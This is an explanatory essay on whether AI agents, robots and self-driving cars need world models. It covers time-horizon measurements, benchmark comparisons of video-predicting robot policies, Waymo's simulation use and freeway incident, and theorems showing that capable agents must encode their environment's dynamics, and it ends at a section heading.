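Sokoban and ARC-AGI-3 levels take people minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how models cope with longer tasks, most of them in software. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. (This is different from the horizon of a plan.)

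In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reports that the time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. To succeed half the time, an agent can leave a mistake uncorrected on only about 0.07% of steps. Agents that succeed this often must either choose their steps very carefully or be good at noticing and repairing their mistakes.

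Mistakes in software are unusually easy to fix, though. An agent can run the code, read the error message and restore the previous version, so it can do well with a fairly short plan and frequent tests. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent can keep working towards a goal, but weaker evidence that it can foresee the consequences of an action it can't undo.

### What turn-based games leave out

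An agent can win a game with an incomplete world model, because it only needs to know what happens along the route to the goal. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't prove that the agent could answer other questions about the game.

AutumnBench, described in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), tests this more directly. It has 43 small grid worlds that a player can explore without any goal or score before getting a task it didn't know about in advance. The player might have to fill in a hidden part of a sequence, plan a route to a goal or notice when one of the rules has changed. A player that had learned only how to win would struggle to fill in the hidden part or notice the changed rule.

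In that 2025 study, 517 people did better than three leading AI models. More computing power helped the models in some of the worlds but not in others. The models were released well before GPT-6 Astra, and a similar human lead on ARC-AGI-3 disappeared within six months, so the result is weak evidence about the best current models. AutumnBench is still better designed than ARC-AGI-3 to test whether a model has learned how an environment works or only how to succeed in it.

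Both tests use simple grids, which removes many of the difficulties of the physical world. ARC-AGI-3 was deliberately designed to test reasoning rather than perception. The player doesn't have to react quickly, because the game waits for each move. The player also doesn't have to estimate an object's weight or judge how far to trust a blurry camera.

The biggest simplification is that an agent can learn the rules exactly. An agent that has worked out ft09 can plan 50 clicks ahead as reliably as it plans one, because its model has no errors to add up over a long rollout. A robot's world model always has some error, so its long rollouts are less reliable.

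As in chess, the broad and strict senses of counterfactual planning are nearly the same here, because the agent can try another plan from the same position, in the game or in its program. Courtis and colleagues say that OPINE-World would need significant changes to work in environments with chance or continuous motion. Its method for finding missing information assumes that when results differ, the agent can observe the cause. But if a robot pushes the same cup twice and it slides 9 cm and then 11 cm, the camera image may contain nothing that explains the difference.

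## Do world models make robots and cars more capable?

Engineers can train a robot without a world model. They record people steering it by remote control, then train a network to copy them. This works well enough that it isn't obvious what a world model would add.

### Two ways to train a robot

A vision-language-action model starts as a network trained on pictures and text from the internet. Training on robot demonstrations then teaches it to turn a camera image and an instruction directly into movements. The internet training helps it recognize a mug and interpret "put it in the sink". But as Yuan, Dong and colleagues point out in *Fast-WAM* (2026), that training mostly uses still images, which don't show how things move when someone acts on them.

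A *world action model* starts from a video generator instead. Most world action models first generate a short video of the task being done and then work out which movements would produce it. In symbols,

P(actions | image, instruction) = sum over possible videos of P(video | image, instruction) × P(actions | image, instruction, video)

Suppose people pick up a mug by the handle 60% of the time and by the rim 40%. The first factor covers which grasp the video shows, and the second covers the movements that match it.

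The first factor predicts what will happen given an instruction rather than an action, so despite its name it isn't a world model in the narrow sense. The video it predicts usually shows the robot doing the job properly. A planner couldn't use this factor to find out whether a harder push would knock a mug over.

Prediction can help a robot in three ways, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. During training, a network that has to predict the next few frames learns how mugs tip and towels fold, even if it never predicts frames once the robot is working. Engineers can also use a world model as a simulator to train or test a policy without a real robot, as Dreamer 4's developers did with Minecraft. Finally, the robot can make predictions while deciding what to do, which researchers call imagination.

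### Few tests compare the two designs

Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* that researchers can't yet answer the title's question because hardly any benchmarks test it. They catalogued 160 benchmarks from 2017 to 2026. Of these, 113 run a policy and count its successes, 43 score predictions without acting on them, and only four turn predictions into actions. Only 11 of the 160 explicitly compare a world model with a direct policy.

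Even 11 seems too high a count. Several of the 11 date from 2019 to 2021, before vision-language-action models existed, and most of those are reasoning puzzles in which no robot performs a task.

According to Jena and colleagues, a fair test would run both designs on the same tasks under the same conditions and report the difference in success separately for each ability. Prediction should help more when an object is hidden or the task is long, and a single average could mask that. They also found that benchmarks almost never measure counterfactual abilities by having a robot act, although a world model should help most with these abilities.

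Their survey covers standard benchmarks, but individual research teams have run their own matched comparisons. Two from 2026 that use the same video generator seem to reach opposite conclusions.

### Does the robot need to imagine the future?

In the first comparison, Yuan and colleagues separated the benefit of learning to predict video from the benefit of generating it while controlling a robot. Their system, Fast-WAM, combines Wan2.2, a video generator with 5 billion parameters, with a 1-billion-parameter network that chooses the robot's movements. Fast-WAM learns to predict future frames during training. When it controls the robot, it passes the current image through the video network once and chooses movements without generating future frames.

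The Fast-WAM paper compares its model with two versions that do generate video of the future, one producing the video and movements together and the other producing the video first. A fourth version has the same design as Fast-WAM but was not trained to predict video.

On RoboTwin, a simulated test with more than 50 two-armed tasks, Fast-WAM succeeded 91.8% of the time. The versions that imagined the future scored 90.6% and 91.3%, so imagining the future did not improve the average success rate. Without training to predict video, Fast-WAM succeeded 83.8% of the time and failed about twice as often. Results were similar on LIBERO, a simulated test of 40 simpler tasks.

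The averages hide large differences between tasks. Generating the video first lowered success at pressing a stapler from 94% to 54%, but raised success at moving a stapler onto a pad from 71% to 87%. The drop may have occurred because pressing a stapler barely changes the picture, so a predicted video contains little information about how to do it. Each figure comes from 200 attempts, so the gaps are too large to be explained by chance in the attempts, but repeating the training might produce different gaps.

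Yuan and colleagues also trained a real robot to fold towels using 60 hours of demonstrations. The version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Of their own versions, the one that generated video first succeeded most often, but it took 810 milliseconds to choose each batch of movements, compared with 190 for Fast-WAM.

The best model at folding towels was π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence that had already been trained on a lot of robot data. Without that training, π0.5 did much worse than every version that had learned to predict video. Video prediction therefore seems to be a substitute for robot data, which is expensive to collect, so a company that already has plenty of robot data may gain less from video prediction.

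All of this testing used settings similar to the ones in training. Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, repeated the comparison in settings the robot had never seen. They trained both designs on DROID, a collection of 95,000 recordings of a robot arm in 564 different scenes, and tested them on three tasks in simulation and three on a real robot. The table puts the two studies side by side:

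| Test | Never learned to predict video | Learned to predict video, doesn't imagine | Imagines the video first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin (familiar) | 83.8% | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| LIBERO (familiar) | 93.5% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| DROID, simulated (unfamiliar) | – | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| DROID, real robot (unfamiliar) | – | 13.3% | 80.0% |

In unfamiliar settings, the robot that didn't predict the future often handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or abandoned its target after one missed grasp and went for something else. When it had to put three blocks in a bowl, it placed at least one in 80% of attempts but never all three. The robot that made predictions before acting placed all three in 85% of attempts.

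Kapoor and colleagues think a generated video helps because it commits the system to one particular future. A network given only the present image of the mug has to represent the handle grasp and the rim grasp at once. In a familiar kitchen it can fall back on movements from its training, but in a new one it has no basis for choosing between the grasps unless a generated video shows one of them.

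If that is right, the robot can act without the finished video. A generator of this kind turns each sample of random noise into one video. Kapoor and colleagues trained theirs to do this in a single pass, and also to run backwards, from video to noise. To train the robot, they ran the generator backwards from each recording to find the noise that would have produced it. They then passed that noise through the network once and trained the robot to choose its movements from the network's internal activity. In use, the robot draws fresh noise, passes it through the network once and chooses its movements from the resulting activity.

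The fastest version of this system, iWAM, succeeded 91.7% of the time in the simulated tests and 85% on the real robot, with about a sixth of the delay of generating the video. Replacing the backwards step with random noise in training reduced success in the simulated tests to below 3%. The noise might have corresponded to grasping the handle while the recorded movements went for the rim, so the robot couldn't learn to connect the noise with the movements.

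The real-robot tests involved 60 attempts per system, so the gap between iWAM's 85% and the 80% for full imagination is three attempts, which could be luck. The gap of more than 65 points between imagining and not imagining is too large to be luck. But π0.5, which doesn't generate a future, scored 65% on the simulated tasks, compared with 9.2% for Fast-WAM. Imagination is therefore one way to cope with new settings, and a lot of varied robot experience is another. It would also help if a team without a competing system repeated the comparison.

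The studies' findings are more consistent than their headline results suggest. Learning to predict video helps in almost every case the researchers tested. Simulating outcomes when choosing an action can help a great deal in new settings but adds little in familiar ones.

However, neither study tests planning. Each system predicts one future and acts on it, whereas V-JEPA 2's planner compares hundreds of candidate actions. Kapoor and colleagues suggest generating several futures from different noise samples, estimating how well each would turn out and acting on the best, but they haven't tried it.

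### What robots can do now

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released its latest robot model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. That term describes how the model acts, so its training may still have included video prediction. Fast-WAM was trained to predict video, yet it also goes straight from image to movement when in use.

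According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It picked the brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the right containers, with 96% success. As in hierarchical planning, one model (Gemini Robotics ER) kept track of the overall job while another (Gemini Robotics 2.5) controlled the arms and hands.

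Google DeepMind called this a proof of concept and didn't say how many attempts the robot made or whether it kept up with the line. A 96% success rate is impressive for a humanoid, but a factory needs a higher one. If failures are independent, a robot with that rate completes 20 tasks in a row only 44% of the time.

The company also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some of the improvements over an earlier model. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. All three tasks involve contact that is hard to predict.

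In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he wildly underestimated what a robot could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected robots to need a sense of force to spread peanut butter or put a key in a lock, but Physical Intelligence's robots had no force sensors and learned the tasks from more video demonstrations.

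Contact may still be hard to model, but these robots can handle some of it without measuring force or explicitly predicting it. However, someone has to demonstrate each task hundreds of times. At 300 demonstrations per task, a robot would need 60,000 demonstrations to learn 200 household jobs, unless training on one job helped with others.

General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is a strong result for a model that wasn't built to control robots, but it is far too unreliable for a machine that weighs as much as a person.

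How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on the software between them. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. The language model then chooses where to go and what to pick up, and the controller handles balance and grip. Success with this arrangement is good evidence that a language model can decide what a robot should do next, but much weaker evidence that it can predict physical motion, such as how a cup will slide.

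### When someone moves the mug

Production lines are among the most predictable places for a robot to work, but a home changes every day, and small changes can still ruin a robot's performance.

Kapoor and colleagues measured this with LIBERO-PRO, which takes the LIBERO tasks and changes one thing about each. The table shows how often robots succeeded after training on the original tasks:

| What changed | Imagines first | Doesn't imagine |
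|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| The wording of the instruction | 98.0% | 94.7% |
| The objects' appearance or other attributes | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| The task itself | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Where the objects start | 10.9% | 10.5% |

A robot that had almost never failed did so nine times out of ten when the objects started in different places. It had probably learned where to reach rather than how to find the mug. Imagination didn't solve this problem, although it helped a lot with DROID.

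The training data may explain why. LIBERO has only about 50 demonstrations of each task, in very similar scenes. A video generator that has adapted to those scenes may well generate video of the arm going to the usual place. DROID's recordings come from hundreds of scenes, so a robot that learns from them can't rely on the mug always being on the left.

Even with varied data, results in new places depend on the task. In simulated DROID tests, π0.5 put a cube in a bowl in 95% of attempts, but put a can in a mug in only 55% and a banana in a bin in only 45%. These were also short tasks on a single table. In a real kitchen, the objects, their positions and the task would all change at once.

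### Testing a robot inside a world model

Testing a robot in new settings is slow, because a person has to put everything back after each attempt. A conventional simulator avoids this resetting, but someone has to build every scene. A third option is to run the robot's control policy inside a learned world model and see whether it completes the task there.

Earlier studies found that world models can predict fairly well which policies will do best. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models also predict how a policy will fail. They ran the same policies in seven world models and, for reference, either in a conventional simulator or on a real G1 humanoid robot. The reference tests included 6,500 simulated attempts and 400 real ones, in which the G1 swept up rubbish or collected clothes.

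In one case, the real robot reached for a cloth but dropped it, while the world model showed it trying to pick up the basket. Both attempts failed, so the prediction would pass a test that counts only successes. But an engineer who trusted the world model would try to improve the robot's understanding of the task, when the actual problem was its grip.

Zhang and colleagues sorted failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. Suppose a policy makes planning errors in 10% of attempts and execution errors in 30%, but the world model shows 20% and 10%. The world model is off by 10 and 20 percentage points, an average error of 15. On RoboTwin, the seven world models had average errors of 15.9 to 33.5 points.

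All seven world models were poor at showing which policies tended to fail at which stage, for example while carrying the cloth or while putting it down. This includes the model that best predicted the policies' overall success rates.

The last test matters most for safety. The researchers looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving or turning an object, that made a policy much less successful. They then made the same changes in the world models, which understated the effect in 95.2% of cases on RoboTwin. For example, moving a basket might cut a robot's real success rate from 80% to 20%, while the world model predicts a fall to only 65%. Someone relying on the world model would conclude that the robot was ready for a home where objects get moved.

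This doesn't prove that the world models are too optimistic in general. Zhang and colleagues chose changes that caused a large drop, so a world model that responded at random would also understate most of the drops. Still, these are the changes that a tester needs to find. The video generators that barely responded when researchers moved one domino had a similar weakness.

For now, a world model seems useful for choosing the most promising of several policies before trying them on a real robot. It is a poor basis for judging whether a robot is safe in untested conditions.

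### Tornadoes, elephants and road works

Self-driving cars need simulation more than factory robots do, because the situations that worry engineers most are rare. An event that happens once every 50 million miles would occur about five times in 270 million miles of driving. Five examples are too few to train or test a car properly, and engineers can't safely stage many more.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, began using a world model for this purpose in February 2026. The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, whose broad training lets it generate scenes that Waymo's cars have almost never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant in the road or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. The adapted model generates laser-scanner readings as well as images because the driving software uses both.

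Engineers can control a simulation by arranging the scene, describing conditions such as the weather in words, or changing what the car does. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. One recording of a near miss could then become hundreds of variations, with a wetter road, a later braking point or an extra cyclist.

Such a simulator is valuable because the events it generates are rare, but that also makes its output hard to check. Five recordings of an event are too few to establish whether 5,000 generated versions are realistic. A generated elephant may look perfect but react to an approaching car unlike any real elephant. Changing what the car did in a real recording also raises the earlier problem that a world model may leave out the other car in the side street.

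Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

The Waymo World Model can't explain much of this, because the figures include years of driving before the company adopted it. Nobody has published a comparison of the same cars with and without the model, which would be the equivalent of Yuan and colleagues' test for robots.

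In November 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

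The incident could have had several causes, and a better world model would fix only some of them. The cars might have failed to recognise the barriers, or followed a map that didn't show the closure. They might also have recognised the closure and predicted the traffic correctly, but applied the wrong rule about whether they could go through. These failures would look much the same from the outside, so the incident doesn't prove that the world model was faulty.

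The closure also doesn't contradict the 82% figure, because driving into a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't count as an injury crash. A low crash rate shows that the cars cope well with the situations they meet most often. It is much weaker evidence about how they handle rare ones, such as a line of patrol cars across a freeway. Most human drivers have never seen that either, but they would know not to drive around it.

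## Must a generally capable agent contain a world model?

Many robots work well without predicting anything while they act. For example, a robot can avoid a cereal box by steering away whenever its camera shows the box getting close. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligence in general could work this way. He wrote that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps looking and reacting doesn't need an internal copy of it.

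*Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review named after Brooks's paper, quotes his later remark that critics often accused him of "advocating absolutely no representation". He objected in particular to the traditional view that a machine needs an objective model of the world in which it identifies and tracks every object.

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem proves much less than their claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. The claim seems to contradict Brooks, but the theorem counts any fixed rule for choosing actions as a model, even a rule that picks the same action in every situation. By that standard, a heater that is always on could be a model of the house.

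Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that if an agent can reliably achieve enough different multi-step goals, it must have learned how its environment responds to its actions.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers simple environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the state exactly and get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't choose its actions at random.

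A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen, picking up the cup and putting it in the sink. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, n. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer, and its best choice depends on how likely each is to work.

The *failure rate*, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard on every goal up to depth n.

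Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate, P̂, that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Doing this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function, which is a world model in the narrow sense. This holds regardless of how the agent works or how it was trained.

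### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof works by offering the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot's grasp picks up a cup 70% of the time, and an observer wants to find out that number from the robot's behaviour. The robot has to do one of two things:

- turn left, then try the grasp ten times and succeed at most k times
- turn right, then try the grasp ten times and succeed more than k times

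The robot can't cheat by fumbling on purpose, because the goal specifies the exact position and movement for every attempt. All it can do is choose the more likely alternative at the start. The table shows the odds for different values of k:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
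| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The observer raises k until the robot switches from right to left. This happens at k = 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10.

A robot with a failure rate of 10% would have to switch at the same point. When k = 7, turning left succeeds 62% of the time and turning right 38%. The robot needs a success rate of at least 56%, so it has to turn left. When the odds are closer, an imperfect robot can switch a little early or late.

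The error bound follows from how early or late the switch can be. In N attempts, the expected number of successes is N × P, with a standard deviation of √(NP(1 − P)). Richens and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that the switch must happen within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the expected number. Dividing that distance by N gives an error of at most √(P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ))). Each attempt has two sub-goals, getting into position and getting the right outcome, and the first move adds one more, so the depth is n = 2N + 1. Substituting (n − 1)/2 for N gives the theorem's formula.

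### How accurate the model has to be

For an event with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.24 at n = 11 and 0.07 at n = 101. The table also shows less reliable agents:

| Goal depth n | Attempts | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Even an agent with a 90% failure rate must have an accurate world model if it can maintain that rate on long enough goals.

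The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If a movement spills the coffee 1% of the time, the maximum error at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, larger than the probability itself. The chance of no spills in 50 attempts is 61%, so a perfect agent would always choose "at most k spills", even for k = 0. An agent that thought spills were impossible would make the same choices. A robot carrying hot oil near a toddler would need to know about a risk this small.

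Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. At a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most.

All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. However, these model-based agents planned with an explicit world model that they had learned from the random steps. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has. It doesn't test whether a model-free agent would develop one.

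### Agents that look one step ahead

An agent whose goals concern only the next step doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal choices by such an agent don't reveal any bounds on the transition probabilities, because the agent only has to pick the best action. If a robot's goal is for a cup to be upright a moment from now, and a gentle push is more likely to achieve that than a hard one, it should push gently whether that works 99% of the time or 51%.

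This supports Brooks for tasks in which an agent can react to each new situation. The either-or goals are harder because the robot has to choose one option before it has seen any grasps. Looking at the world more closely doesn't help, since the attempts haven't happened yet.

### Random choices and hidden states

Two papers from early 2026 relax some of the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below 50%. An agent with a failure rate of 50% could choose left or right by coin toss every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The maximum error is also larger, rising from 0.07 to about 0.12 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101.

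Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't randomise. Suppose a perfect robot can aim for either three successful grasps in a row or one failure. If it chooses the three successes, P³ must be at least 1 − P, so P is at least 0.68. If it switches to the failure when the alternative is four successes in a row, P is at most 0.72, so two choices are enough to narrow P to a range of four percentage points.

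Cifuentes's result for hidden states is harder to interpret. The theorem still holds when the agent can't see the state, even if every state looks identical, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing that it has. For the goals in the proof, it can do as well as possible by moving at random after its first choice. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent might know nothing about the hidden states. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if agents were penalised for taking too long.

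*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) deals with hidden states by using goals about observations. The agent bets on whether a series of actions will lead to a particular observation. If it does well on average, it must get most bets right, except those with nearly even odds.

Such an agent also needs a memory. Suppose a robot lifted an opaque cup a minute ago and now sees only its side. If the cup was heavy, the robot should bet that tipping it will make a mess, and if it was light, that it won't. The camera image is the same either way, so a robot that bets well in both cases must have kept some record of the lift.

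Simple bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because a robot should bet on a mess whether the chance of one is 60% or 95%. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between the bet and a series of lotteries with known odds. With ten lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most 5 percentage points. If the agent's choices fall 1% short of the best on average, the limit rises to 15 points.

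None of this gives strict counterfactuals. Nayebi proves that even perfect choices don't, in general, determine them. For example, an agent could choose perfectly in worlds A and B without knowing which one it was in.

### Coping with changed conditions

An earlier theorem, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), concerns changes in the environment instead of new goals. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor must judge which patients are at high risk without making random decisions to see what happens. This requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

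Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all cases, an agent that makes good decisions after every change of this kind must have learned an approximately correct causal model. Their proof is similar to the one with either-or goals. They mix different changes in varying proportions and find the point where the agent's best decision switches. The closer the agent's decisions are to the best possible, the more accurate the model must be.

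Richens and colleagues point out that coping with changed conditions takes more causal knowledge than achieving new goals does. For example, hot coffee and steam usually appear together. A robot with accurate transition probabilities can pursue goals that involve either one without knowing which causes the other. But if someone installs a fan that blows the steam away, the robot has to know that the coffee is still hot.

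The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent is told what has changed, which makes its task easier and so strengthens the result. But the agent must cope with a very large set of changes, covering every relevant variable. The theorem is also limited to decisions that don't affect the environment that determines how well they turn out, such as judging a patient's risk, which excludes actions like pushing a cup. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to actions like these, because the condition mainly simplifies the proof.

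### Having the information and using it

The 2025 theorem shows that an observer can work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses those probabilities to simulate anything. Similarly, someone with enough printed tide tables could work out a lot about how the tides behave, but the tables don't calculate the tides as Kelvin's machine did.

An agent could pass the tests in the proof by looking up answers in a long list. The environment with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. Testing each one with 50 attempts takes about 50 values of k, so a list of 100,000 entries would cover every first move. Another 400 entries could give the action to take in each state to reach each other state. These lists would contain enough information to build an accurate world model, but the agent would never produce a rollout.

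Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a real agent that has to handle all of them couldn't store a list of answers. It would have to work them out from something much more compact. A transition function that the agent can run forward is an obvious candidate, but a large collection of rules of thumb might also work, and the theorem can't distinguish between the two.

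Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not how the agent uses it. They also argue that there is "no model-free path" to general agents and that this strengthens the case for building explicit world models. They are right that no agent can become general without learning how its environment works, but it doesn't follow that the agent needs a separate component to do so. The theorem applies equally to a plain policy network and to a system like Dreamer, so the case for explicit models has to rest on other evidence, such as how much training data each design needs.

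The assumption that every state can be reached from every other also fails in a kitchen, because a robot can't restore a smashed cup. The proof needs this assumption because it relies on repeating the same attempt many times. The theorem therefore doesn't cover environments with irreversible mistakes, although these are the mistakes a planner most needs to foresee.

### A model-free network that plans

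To find out whether an agent plans, researchers have to examine how it makes decisions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network has no built-in world model or search procedure. It learned by trial and error over 250 million steps and does three rounds of internal computation before each move. Networks of this kind have outperformed MuZero at Sokoban, even though MuZero searches with an explicit model.

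The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square on the board, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's internal activity than with the board alone. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

The network seemed to build these routes by searching. It extended them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some puzzles it started with an obvious route, then switched to a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, its plans became better predictions of what it went on to do.

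Bush and colleagues then tested whether the plans controlled the moves. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one it would never take. They also added a signal pointing towards the long route. When they edited the last layer, the network moved the player along the long route in 99% of attempts and pushed a box along the long route in 81%. Random edits of a similar size worked in 28% and 4% of attempts, respectively.

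This is strong evidence that a model-free agent can learn to plan, at least in the broad sense of considering routes and rejecting bad ones before it moves. The evidence that it has a world model is less direct. Rejecting a blocked route requires some way of predicting what a push will do, but Bush and colleagues looked for plans and didn't isolate those predictions.

The Sokoban setup also makes it easier for planning to emerge, because the whole board is visible, nothing happens by chance, and the network's memory has the same 8-by-8 layout as the board. The researchers found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man too, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

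### What this means for current systems

If an AI system can reliably achieve long and varied goals in some environment, it is hard to argue that it contains no information about the consequences of its actions there. LeCun could still argue that the system doesn't run simulations before it acts. But the Sokoban network shows that we can't determine whether a system does so by checking its design for a component labelled "world model".

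The theorem also implies that a system without an accurate model of its environment must fail at some long goals, so critics can make their case by finding those goals. For example, the robot trained on LIBERO failed when objects started in different places, and the taxi network trained on shortest routes failed after a few forced detours. Both failures are consistent with the theorem, because neither system was competent at a wide enough range of goals.

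Success at a single goal, such as winning an ARC-AGI-3 game, is much weaker evidence of a world model. Software agents come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, because people give them a huge variety of goals and the best agents often complete tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. Their success makes it hard to believe that they act without any knowledge of consequences. It doesn't prove that they have accurate models of software, because real computer systems are partly hidden and change over time, and nobody has measured an agent's failure rate over all possible goals.

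If these agents must have a world model, it need only cover the environments in which they are capable. An agent that can carry out almost any software task has to model what its commands will do, but it need not model how far a cup will slide when pushed.

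## Could AI become superhuman without a rich physical world model?

An agent that writes software has to know what its commands will do, but it's less clear that it needs to know how coffee moves in a cup. LeCun and several other leading researchers think AI can't reach human-level intelligence without learning about the physical world. However, language models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

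### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's best-known argument compares the amount of data that a young child and a language model learn from. The table follows the arithmetic in *World Models*, his slides from April 2026. (A token is a word or part of one.)

| | Language model | Four-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Text | Sight |
| Amount | 30 trillion tokens | 16,000 waking hours, or 57.6 million seconds |
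| Data rate | 3 bytes per token | 2 million bytes per second, one for each optic nerve fibre |
| Total | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes |

Reading the text used to train a large language model would take a person about 400,000 years at nine hours a day, yet a young child has already taken in slightly more data through the senses. LeCun concludes that human-level AI requires data from the real world.

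The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A baby who looks at the ceiling for an hour receives over 7 billion bytes, nearly all of them repetition. Children born blind receive none of this visual data and still grow up as intelligent as anyone else, which shows that intelligence doesn't depend on the 10¹⁴ bytes in LeCun's comparison. But they do learn from touch, sound and movement, so they aren't evidence that a mind can become intelligent from text alone.

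V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as many hours as the child has been awake, yet its original planner still needed people to break a simple pick-and-place task into stages. The amount of visual data therefore can't be the main thing AI lacks. A more plausible explanation for children's advantage is that they choose what to look at and push things to see what happens.

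### Reasoning as search

LeCun's other main argument is about reasoning, which he takes to mean searching through a world model for actions that achieve a goal. He says that a system that can't do this depends on huge numbers of examples, and that agents based on language models work "(or don't work)" in this model-free way.

He defines intelligence as the ability to do new tasks with little or no training, and by that standard he finds people far ahead of AI. AI can pass the bar exam, but it can't clear the dinner table and load the dishwasher without practice, as a ten-year-old can, or learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can.

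This is a good argument for having a model, but the model doesn't have to be physical. In a mathematical proof, the state is everything proved so far, an action is the next step, and the rules of logic determine the new state. Finding a proof is a search through a model, as LeCun describes, but the model contains nothing physical. It also predicts each new state exactly, so errors don't build up over a long proof.

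LeCun accepts part of this, acknowledging in his slides that generative models work very well on text and other sequences of symbols. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he said in July that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence.

### What Li and Hassabis think is missing
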